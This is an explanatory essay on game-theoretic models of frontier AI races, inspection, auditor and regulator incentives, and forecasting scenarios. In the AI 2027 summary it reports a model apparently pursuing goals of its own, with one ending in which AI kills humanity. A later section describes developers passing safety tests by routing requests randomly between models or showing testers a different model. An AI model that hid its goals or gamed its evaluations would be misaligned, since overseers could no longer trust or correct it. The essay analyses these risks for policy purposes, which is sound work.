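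Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. A slower lab therefore has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level, which adds risk. In the main calculations, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk overall.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize worth half of the industry's value. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Three level labs each have a one in three chance, while a lab that arrives a year before two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance.

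Gan measures the value of a month's delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard rate added up over the takeoff period. The labs should keep slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worth its cost. Under a rule that applies to all labs, that cost is only the discounting of future profits, 0.25 per cent a month, because every lab arrives later and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes.

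A lab that waits alone bears the same cost, but total risk falls by only a third as much as when all three labs wait. If the prize didn't depend on speed, waiting would therefore have to be three times as valuable, 0.75 per cent a month, before a single lab would do it. Economists call this an externality: the lab ignores the benefit of its restraint to the other two. The lab also loses some of its chance of the prize, which raises the required value by another 7.5 points. For *N* labs, the full condition for waiting is

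value of a month ≥ *Nr* + *κπ*(*N* − 1)

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 7.5 per cent and *π* at 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3 per cent. This is 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

| What the labs do | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
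|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the harm from its own speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Choose separately, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Follow a common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are his own. Even at a research share of 0.06 per cent, the labs' research after 69 months would use more computing power than they had in total at the start, because computing power would have grown almost 3,000-fold. The result depends on that growth continuing for nearly six years.

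It also depends on the labs having 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if US development stopped. If that is right, the last row, with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, better indicates what a US-only rule could achieve.

### How much of the race is due to the prize

In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 per cent. Gan attributes this gap to the contest between labs and to each lab's failure to count all the harm from its own speed. The contest's share depends on which cause he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If he removes the other cause first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per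 cent.

The order matters because the causes multiply each other's effects. When a lab counts only a third of the harm, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to the danger. Making the lab count all of the harm therefore also weakens the contest. A forecaster who quotes the 91 per cent figure should also quote the 39 per cent figure.

The split also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. If Gan assumes that it carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap when he removes it first and 20 per cent when he removes it second. The average of the two falls to 44 per cent, so the harm that labs ignore becomes the larger cause of the gap.

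Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and he set the strength of the contest, *κ*, to the value that makes them do so rather than measuring it. *κ* therefore reflects whatever speed the model's other forces can't explain. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would put only 8 per cent of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81 per cent.

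### One careful lab, or labs that share everything

According to Gan, if one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds every lab. If one lab alone commits to a milder limit of 10 per cent, it achieves a similar proportion, 30 per cent, of the benefit of a common 10 per cent rule.

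Rivals slow down a little here when one lab does, so the common claim that others will take the careful lab's place is too pessimistic for this model. With a smaller prize, however, a modest slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

Gan also considers labs that publish all their capability findings immediately. They then share one frontier, so no lab can get ahead of the others. Each lab's research also brings forward all three labs' arrival, so the ratio of its effect on timing to its effect on danger is the same as under a common rule. This removes both causes of racing, and the labs choose the coordinated pace without enforcement.

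Actual open-source releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and research kept private gives labs a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out foreign companies' ability to use what the labs publish. The result therefore doesn't show that releasing today's AI models would slow the race.

Partial sharing may still help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain between two states in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again, so both have a reason to comply even when they can't monitor each other perfectly. But when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

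### Where the inputs come from

The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the 18-month takeoff and the three labs are inputs to Gan's model. All three come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. Under one proposal, a safety-case regime, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company will create over a future period, and the government would forbid companies to exceed a risk limit.

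To illustrate how the government might set the limit, the AI Futures Project imagined assessors who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent for an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The regime would lower this to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group translated the lower figure into an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. That is about right if the companies contribute equally to the risk over 18 months, but if the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would be nearer 0.6 per cent.

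These numbers are judgements that the group offered "for the sake of example", and it called itself highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan says the same of his scenario and doesn't present it as an estimate of the real risk. Citing the two works as separate evidence for a 75 per cent risk counts a single judgement twice.

Gan treats the fall to 40 per cent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues and computing power stops growing. He then sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause has this effect. But besides causing delay, the safety-case regime would encourage companies to use safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw those that misbehave. If much of the benefit would come from these measures, Gan's model overstates how much delay helps.

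### Where the calibration fails

For some inputs, Gan can find no value of *κ* that makes racing labs choose a 50 per cent research share:

| Input | Value in the main case | No solution if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | below about 13 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | below about 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe after the 12-month pause | 40% | above about 49% |
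| Share of the danger that comes from having a capable model, rather than from training a stronger one | 50% | above about 79% |

Two of these limits exclude estimates that people hold. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's own model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stretch, and the lowest of these are too short for the calibration. He also cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe. Those surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which is probably more dangerous. But a forecaster who thinks 10 per cent is right even for that case can't use these results.

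The labs may still race even if the calibration fails. With a short takeoff, each month of waiting is more dangerous, so slowing down brings less benefit. If Gan keeps *κ* at its original value and shortens the takeoff to nine months, the labs race at the 95 per cent maximum. If the chance of catastrophe is very low, discounting and the harm they ignore are enough on their own to push the labs above the 50 per cent share.

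### When better safety research speeds up the race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain. Gan finds that it reduces danger but makes the labs in his model race harder. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and labs keep their research share at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond by raising that share to 61 per cent, which brings the chance back up to 66 per cent. If every lab must instead devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance falls to 54 per cent when they race and 4 per cent under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, to lower risk without slowing development.

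In a related model, the response can be large enough to raise the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows by chance over time. In each period a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

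In one example, the two states are not very hostile and one is ahead. If the powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states always use it. Just above 17 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits, and above about 20 per cent there is one in which both wait. A small safety improvement that lowered the chance from just above 17 per cent to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. A large enough improvement would still make it less likely.

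The models differ because they treat safety progress differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can develop without risk as long as they stay at the threshold, and they can develop faster when safety advances faster. In the other two models, safety progress makes a risky choice less risky, so competitors choose it more often. Before predicting that a safety breakthrough will calm a race, a forecaster should ask whether it would give developers a safe way to progress or only make moving fast less risky.

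Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing developer has a reasonable chance of winning, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the danger falls once it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the trailing developer is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises when it draws level. So a forecaster needs to know more than the gap between two developers to predict how recklessly they will behave.

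### Would a voluntary slowdown last?

Fudenberg and Koh find that a slowdown can last without a law if the hazard is high enough and the firms can see each other's progress soon enough. Gan finds that a voluntary promise to adopt the common pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Gan's labs race despite facing greater danger. Their 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to an average hazard of 0.92 a year, compared with 0.05 in the earlier example. With *g* at 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.92, racing would remain an equilibrium for Fudenberg and Koh's firms only if *α* were at least 1.85, which means that a year of full-speed work would have to multiply a firm's profits more than sixfold. The comparison is rough because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can choose a completely safe speed, an option Gan's labs lack.

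The two models disagree mainly because they differ in what a rival can do after someone breaks the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time and the race has no finish, so a firm that cheats can expect years of retaliation. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so rivals can't respond to cheating, and retaliation would be pointless once someone had won the prize. Real developers can react, but perhaps not quickly enough. When labs run at full speed in Gan's main case, the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three months and brings three-quarters of the danger. A three-month delay in discovering a lab's internal progress might do little harm to a slowdown today but could last for the whole decisive phase of a takeoff.

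Retaliation can also destroy an agreement that everyone wants to keep. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by all companies could let them slow down voluntarily in small steps, but it calls this arrangement very fragile, because one defection could send everyone back to racing. A false alarm could also restart the race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model observe each other accurately, though sometimes late, so they never retaliate by mistake.

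The forecaster in the running example gave a joint slowdown a probability of 0.5. She could reach that figure by giving a probability of 0.6 that the developers can detect and answer a breach in time, and 0.4 that they can't. If she thinks a slowdown has a 0.7 chance of happening and lasting in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Suppose embedded assessors then start reporting on unreleased models, and she raises the 0.6 to 0.8. The chance of a joint slowdown rises to 0.6, and each developer's chance of reaching the capability threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.51. But the chance that at least one of the three reaches it falls only from 0.72 to 0.71, because she expects developers to build the capability fairly often even during a slowdown.

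## Modelling a developer that is inspected

Embedded assessors can help rivals notice when a developer breaks an agreement. They can also deter violations, depending on how often they look, what they can find and what happens to a developer they catch. Inspection games, which mathematicians first studied for arms control, combine these three factors in one model.

Suppose a rule requires a developer to run certain safety tests before each release. The developer can comply, or violate the rule by skipping them. An inspector, such as a regulator or an external evaluator, can check or not. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Five numbers determine the payoffs:

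- *b* is the developer's gain from a violation, for example from releasing earlier.
- *F* is the fine, or any other loss, that the developer suffers if the inspector catches it.
- *d* is the probability that a check detects a violation.
- *c* is the cost of a check to the inspector.
- *L* is the harm from an undetected violation, as the inspector values it. Detection prevents this harm.

The table uses *b* = 2, *F* = 10, *d* = 0.8, *c* = 1 and *L* = 5, with the developer's average payoff first in each cell.

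| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer violates** | −6, −2 | 2, −5 |

No cell in the payoff table is a Nash equilibrium. If the inspector always checks, the developer complies. The inspector then has no reason to pay for checks, and once it stops, the developer violates again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

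Let *i* be the probability of a check. Violating gives the developer *b* − *idF* on average and complying gives it 0, so it is indifferent when *i* = *b*/(*dF*). Let *v* be the probability of a violation. A check costs *c* and prevents harm worth *vdL* on average, so the inspector is indifferent when *v* = *c*/(*dL*). With these numbers, *i* is 2/(0.8 × 10) = 0.25 and *v* is 1/(0.8 × 5) = 0.25. The model does not require anyone to choose at random, because *v* can also be the share of developers that violate the rule, or the inspector's estimate of how likely a violation is.

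### What fines and access change

The developer's gain and fine determine how often the inspector checks, while the inspector's cost and concern about harm determine how often the developer violates. This has some odd consequences:

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Caught per 100 releases | Missed per 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 5 | 20 |
| Fine doubled to 20 | 12.5% | 25% | 2.5 | 22.5 |
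| Detection halved to 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of a check halved to 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 10 |

Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the inspector inspects less often until violating is as attractive as before. Halving the chance that an inspection detects a violation doubles both rates. Restricted access to a developer's systems might have this effect.

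The number of violations caught is therefore a poor measure of how well the developer behaves. It halves both when the fine doubles and when checks become cheaper, but the developer behaves better only in the second case. When inspectors' access gets worse, they catch twice as many violations but also miss twice as many.

The equilibrium exists only if *dF* is greater than *b* and *dL* is greater than *c*. In the example, both conditions fail if *d* drops below 0.2. Checks then prevent too little harm to be worth their cost, so the inspector never checks and the developer always violates. A larger fine would not deter the developer, because the inspector would still never check.

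The inspector's threshold also shows when a developer's record should prompt a check. Suppose the inspector expects only an adversarial developer to violate the rule. The forecaster in the running example originally gave that type a weight of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.25, so a check wouldn't have been worthwhile. After the broken pledge the weight was 0.31, so a check would have been worthwhile. If the chance of detecting a violation were halved, the threshold would be 0.5, and a check wouldn't be worthwhile even after the broken pledge.

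### Committing to a rate in advance

These results change if the inspector can publicly commit to how often it will check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. If the inspector commits to checking 26 per cent of releases, a violation gives the developer 2 − 0.26 × 8 = −0.08 on average, so the developer always complies. The inspector spends 0.26 per release on checks, compared with an average loss of 1.25 per release without commitment. Higher fines also become useful, because doubling the fine halves the checks needed to deter violations.

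This commitment is hard to keep because checks find nothing once the developer complies, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip some. A law that fixes the inspection rate, or a public random draw, could prevent that.

A fixed rate also gives the developer a reason to restrict access. If it could lower *d* from 0.8 to 0.7 while the inspector kept checking 26 per cent of releases, it would again gain from violating, by 0.18 on average. In the game without commitment, the inspector would respond by checking more often, and the developer would gain nothing unless it lowered *d* below 0.2. An inspector that commits to a rate should therefore raise it automatically when access gets worse.

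The results also depend on what the inspector wants. If it keeps the fines it imposes, each detection is worth *L* + *F* to it, and the violation rate in the example falls to 1/(0.8 × 15), or about 8 per cent. A larger fine would then reduce violations even without commitment. It would also give the inspector a reason to invent violations, which this model leaves out.

### When silence reveals bad news

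An inspector has less to do if the developer volunteers the evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why even a self-interested seller might do so. Suppose a developer's score on a safety test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The developer can prove its score or say nothing, but can't forge a result. It wants outsiders to believe the model is as safe as possible.

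If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would expect a score of 50, so any developer with more than 50 would publish. The developers still silent would then have scores below 50, averaging 25, so those with more than 25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so outsiders should assume that a silent developer scored 0.

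The selective developer in this argument ends up as open as a cooperative one. So where the argument holds, we learn little about which type a developer is from seeing it publish a result.

The argument works less well when disclosure harms the developer, for example by helping competitors, as Anthropic feared with METR's report. Suppose publishing is as bad for a developer as a 10-point drop in outsiders' estimate of its score. If developers with scores below *t* stay silent, outsiders expect a silent developer's score to be *t*/2. A developer that scored exactly *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* is 20. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, *t* rises to 60 and most developers stay silent.

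The argument also weakens when outsiders don't know whether the developer has any evidence. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it ran the test. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. Developers publish only scores above about 41, which is also the score that outsiders expect from a silent developer. If outsiders are 90 per cent sure that the test took place, the cutoff falls to 24, and if they are certain, it falls to 0. A public register of the tests a developer runs could therefore lead it to publish many bad results, even if no rule required it to.

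AI developers also have a reason to stay silent because their audiences want different things. A high score on a test of hacking ability may please investors but alarm regulators. If a developer withholds its score, outsiders can't tell whether the score would have disappointed investors or alarmed regulators. This analysis also assumes that published results are genuine and complete, but developers can choose which of several scores to publish.

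### Paying auditors to stay alert

The inspector in the inspection game checks because it cares about the harm, but a private auditor may care more about its fee. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should pay such auditors, using the many-round race model from *To regulate or not*. An auditor that invests in good tools loses 1 before any government payment, while one that does poor work breaks even. In the paper's main example, a good auditor detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and a poor one never does. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how safe to be, but the government can't observe this directly.

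The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Alternatively, it could pay every auditor and take the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues call the latter a vigilant incentive. Their formulas give these profits for an auditor when the payment is 1.2:

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
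|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it shows the case where a good auditor changes what companies do. Under the bounty, that auditor loses 1 because it has deterred every company and has none left to catch. A larger bounty would not change this. In the simulations, auditors stop investing and companies behave as if there were no auditors.

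With the vigilant incentive, good auditors earn more than poor ones in the last row as long as the payment exceeds 1, the extra cost of good work. Many auditors then invest, and companies become safer in the range of risks where they would all gain if everyone were safe but race anyway. But when companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors gradually become complacent and some companies become unsafe again.

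Paying auditors more would reduce this, but above a payment of about 2.8, good auditors profit even if companies are always unsafe. They therefore keep investing where they deter nobody, and they slow down companies whose risk-taking the model counts as socially useful. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation and find much more of it when the government inspects every company itself, although direct inspection deters more unsafe behaviour. However, they judge social usefulness mainly by the companies' own payoffs. When they add large harms to outsiders, overregulation is no longer an important concern.

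The vigilant incentive requires a government that can check the auditors' work and discover what they missed. The incentive may also work less well for frontier AI than the main results suggest, because few companies develop frontier AI. The simulations have 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. In the 2024 journal version of *Both eyes open*, the benefit is weaker with only about ten companies, though reducing the number of auditors to about ten makes no difference.

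Governments can also create a bounty by accident if evaluators win future work by finding violations. An evaluator who deters a developer from committing violations will then look less impressive than one who keeps catching them. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend that reputation systems reward truthful reports rather than the number of violations found.

### Users who check the regulator

Public regulators can also neglect enforcement. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), users decide whether to adopt an AI product, companies decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt. In the basic version of the model, users can't tell which regulators enforce the rules. Regulators that neglect enforcement get the same funding and save the cost of enforcing, so in the long run no regulator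 enforces the rules and companies make unsafe products. Users still adopt these products if they gain from them on balance, and otherwise adopt nothing.

Harsher punishment for companies doesn't help here because, much as in the inspection game, it gives regulators no new reason to enforce the rules. Alalawi and colleagues therefore try changing the regulators' incentives. Rewarding regulators for each unsafe company they catch produces some enforcement if the product isn't too risky for users. But it can also produce an endless cycle in which enforcement makes companies safe, regulators then find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe products return.

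Enforcement is more stable if users can see regulators' records and adopt only products overseen by a regulator with a good record. In the main example, adoption brings a regulator funding of 4 and enforcement costs 0.5. When all users are this discerning and all companies are safe, a regulator gains 3.5 by continuing to enforce the rules, because users would otherwise leave. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by continuing, and discerning users can't sustain safe development. These users may even be worse off, because they no longer adopt unsafe products that would still have benefited them.

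Checks on frontier models need expensive hardware and scarce experts, so the high-cost case may be the relevant one. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments build their own capacity to assess models and subsidise promising evaluators. They also suggest that evaluators register their planned tests in advance. Outsiders would then know what evidence to expect and could infer more when none is published.

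*Trust or Check?* (2026) instead models users' trust as how rarely they monitor an AI system. If users stop checking completely, companies can gradually shift more of the risk onto them. So a survey that finds high public trust in AI companies could be a reason to expect those companies to be less careful in future.

### Journalists as inspectors

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, leave the regulator out of their model. Users can pay for reports from good media, which identify safe and unsafe companies correctly 90 per cent of the time in the main case, or follow bad media, which guess. They can also ignore the media and either always or never adopt the companies' AI.

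If all users follow the good media, a safe company sells to 90 per cent of them and an unsafe one to 10 per cent. A sale is worth 0.4, so safety earns a company an extra 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is more than the 0.1 it costs. If the media's reports were right only 60 per cent of the time, safety would earn an extra 0.08, which is less than it costs.

In the full model, some users don't follow good media, which makes the conditions for safe development stricter. Companies stop developing AI safely when safety costs them more than about 0.25 or good reports cost users more than about 0.35. The reports also have to be more accurate when either cost is higher.

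Even when media scrutiny works, it moves in cycles. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for reports and adopt every product. Unsafe companies exploit this until reports become worth paying for again. The outcome also depends on how companies, users and media behave at the start. Of more than 1.17 million combinations of initial behaviour, 38.6 per cent led to a state in which every company was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally try a strategy at random, could escape that state.

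Media pressure has sometimes worked on AI companies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a Vox investigation that revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI then removed the clauses. Publicity could work here because the contracts were easy to understand once they had leaked. Journalists would find it much harder to tell whether an unreleased model was safe.

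The models of users and media also focus on harm to the product's users, who can protect themselves by refusing it. Customers have less reason to punish a developer whose AI works well for them but helps someone else build a weapon. The payoffs are all assumed rather than measured, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the way that AI development and regulation shape each other as an open research area. A forecaster can use these models to ask who will keep paying for checks after several years in which the checks find nothing, but not to predict how many years it will take for others to stop.

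### Rules that a developer can pass by randomising

An inspector can be diligent and well paid and still enforce a rule that developers can game. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80 per cent of dangerous requests and answer more than 80 per cent of harmless ones. A developer has two models that both fail:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 100% | 70% |
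| Lenient model | 70% | 100% |
| Random mixture of the two | 85% | 85% |

If the developer sends each request to one of the two models at random, its service passes the inspection, although it has improved neither model. A user who keeps resending a dangerous request will soon reach the lenient model.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves when a regulator can avoid this problem. The regulator sees only how a service responds to a limited number of tests, and wants every compliant provider to enter the market and every non-compliant one to stay out by choice. It can achieve both exactly when the set of non-compliant patterns of results is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so if the threshold is refusing 80 per cent of dangerous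 requests, a service that refuses exactly 80 per cent has to count as failing.

Checklists usually don't meet this condition. Each item may be enforceable alone, but a provider is non-compliant if it fails any of them, and the combined set of failing patterns usually has gaps that a mixture of those patterns can fall into. The regulator could close the gaps by banning every such mixture, but it would then also reject an honest developer whose single model scores 85 per cent on both tests, because its results look the same as the mixture's.

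It can avoid the choice by requiring only that the average of the two scores is above 86 per cent. Both models then fail with an average of 85, and so does any mixture of them, because mixing models can't raise the average above that of the best one. But a model that refused only 75 per cent of dangerous requests and answered all the harmless ones would pass with an average of 87.5, although it failed the original rule. An average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another, which may be unacceptable when the low score reflects a dangerous weakness.

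For rules that do meet the condition, Singh and colleagues show that an entry fee can keep non-compliant providers out even though tests are sometimes wrong. In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and a licence is worth at most 250. If non-compliant providers pass the regulator's test no more than 6 per cent of the time, they can expect to earn at most 0.06 × 250 = 15, which is no more than the fee, so they have no reason to enter. A compliant provider that passes half the time can expect 125 from a licence worth the full 250, so it still has reason to enter.

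This works only if providers respond to expected profit and have nothing else to gain from entering. A developer that hoped to win a race to AGI might pay the fee even if it expected to lose money. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's evidence comes from the service that customers will get, so it offers no protection against a developer that shows testers a different model. Volkswagen in effect did this when its software made engines run cleaner during emissions tests.

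The regulator in this model can't look inside the service. An inspector who could see that the developer was using two models could test each one separately, and both would fail. Better access can therefore raise the detection rate *d* and also let regulators enforce some rules that they couldn't enforce with any amount of outside testing.

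## Writing scenarios and running role-play exercises

The inspection game gives each of its two players two options. Anyone who uses it therefore assumes that the developer won't bribe the inspector, lobby against the rule or move its work abroad. Scenarios and role-play exercises can reveal such omitted options. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, in which the author works out how each event could lead to the next. In a role-play exercise, people play companies and governments and make their decisions.

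### From a list of actors to early signs

A scenario writer first chooses the actors, and the list can be short. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about a race to build advanced AI. When they tried adding more teams to early versions, those that neither developed advanced AI nor directly governed it had few moves and tended not to change the outcome much. The forecaster in the running example might choose the developer, its closest rival, an external evaluator and a government.

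The scenario writer then lists what each actor can do and what it knows. The developer knows what its unreleased model can do, the evaluator knows what the developer has shown it, and the government may know only what the developer reports. Without such a list, the writer can easily have a minister respond to a danger that only the developer could have seen.

Scenario writers should treat the developer's cooperation as a variable with stated values, such as cooperative, selective and adversarial. Every branch should start on the same date with the same technology, so that any difference between the endings comes from the developer's conduct. If the careless developer is also the only one to make a sudden breakthrough, readers can't tell whether the carelessness or the breakthrough caused the disaster.

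The forecaster then writes out each branch, a few months at a time, or asks people to role-play it. At each decision, the actor should do what makes sense given what it knows and wants. Finally, she names an early sign for each branch, which is an event that outsiders could observe and that would be much less likely in the other branches.

### A grid of four branches

Suppose a developer's own tests show that an unreleased model can carry out long cyberattacks without human help. What happens next depends on whether developers are open to evaluators and whether governments can verify what developers tell them, for example with their own testers and a register of AI chips.

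| Developers | Governments | What follows | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Can verify | The government repeats the tests and sets conditions for release that rivals must also meet | A state laboratory publishes results for an unreleased model that match the developer's |
| Open | Can't verify | The developer delays release but can't be sure that its rivals are doing the same | An evaluator publishes unfavourable findings, and ministers have no figures of their own |
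| Closed | Can verify | The government finds the model and forces the developer to disclose it | A regulator announces a training run that the developer had not reported |
| Closed | Can't verify | The developer uses the model internally, and outsiders learn of it too late to prepare | The first public news of a major capability comes from a leak |

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to the second row, because the company gave the researchers access but outsiders could not check the key evidence.

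Suppose the forecaster gives a 0.6 chance that developers are open and, independently, a 0.3 chance that governments can verify. From top to bottom, the four branches then have probabilities of 0.18, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.28. She puts the chance that the first news of a major capability comes from a leak at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in those branches. If such a leak occurs, the probability of the last branch rises from 0.28 to 0.65 by Bayes' rule. She would learn much less from a new safety policy on the developer's website, because developers would probably publish one in all four branches.

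### *AI 2027* as a prediction

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on their own research and about 25 role-play exercises. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and rests on three assumptions about how developers and governments behave.

In the scenario "AI 2027", a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its strongest models for its own research, and only a small circle of staff and officials know what they can do. After China steals one of the models, the company and the US government race ahead because they fear that any delay will let China catch up. The public later learns from a whistleblower that the newest model may be pursuing goals of its own.

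A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using that model. In one ending they carry on, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other they slow down, bring in outside researchers and switch to models that people can monitor more easily, and humans remain in control. Both endings start from the same technology but differ in the committee's decision, so comparing them shows how reversing the assumption that developers race would change the outcome. Semafor summarised the work as a prediction that humanity "doesn't make it" if AI progress continues unchecked, which describes only the first ending.

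AI 2027 has no branch that reverses the secrecy. If embedded assessors had worked at OpenBrain from the start of 2027, officials and rivals could have learned about its models many months before the leak. In the race models, such information can make rivals less careful or help them sustain a slowdown, so anyone writing this branch would have to decide whether the companies already have an agreement that relies on this information.

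A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. It makes more sense to score the steps separately, and to score predictions about conduct separately from predictions about speed. Naam's objections and the AI Futures Project's own comparison with events are about speed. On conduct, the scenario looks too pessimistic in at least one respect. OpenBrain seriously considers slowing down only after the leak in October 2027, whereas the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. But their endorsement committed them to far less than what OpenBrain does in the second ending.

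### *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2040 date is therefore not the group's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

A prediction is wrong if events turn out differently, while a recommendation is wrong if the plan would fail when tried or if trying it would do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments adopt the plan and a 50 per cent chance that it then lasts long enough. Its chance of success is 5 per cent, but it could still be the best plan to recommend if the alternatives are worse and a failed attempt does little harm.

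The plan depends on each government complying with an agreement and making its own developers comply. It also depends on openness. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a requirement that new algorithmic ideas be "totally transparent to the public". Another commenter observes that the authors expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. On that reading, the plan can still succeed if alignment research has advanced enough by then.

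The plan looks more dangerous if developers are assumed to disobey the agreement, and it is especially vulnerable to one that hides its research. A commenter points out that most of the AI progress in the scenario comes from growing computing power, while the agreement holds back better algorithms. If a laboratory secretly found a much better algorithm, the chips needed to exploit it would already exist.

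The critic who quoted the openness requirement similarly fears that researchers who can communicate freely may well publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. He thinks the law should therefore punish people for spreading such knowledge. Someone replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors added that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but he was open to stricter rules if there were political will and a way to reduce the harm.

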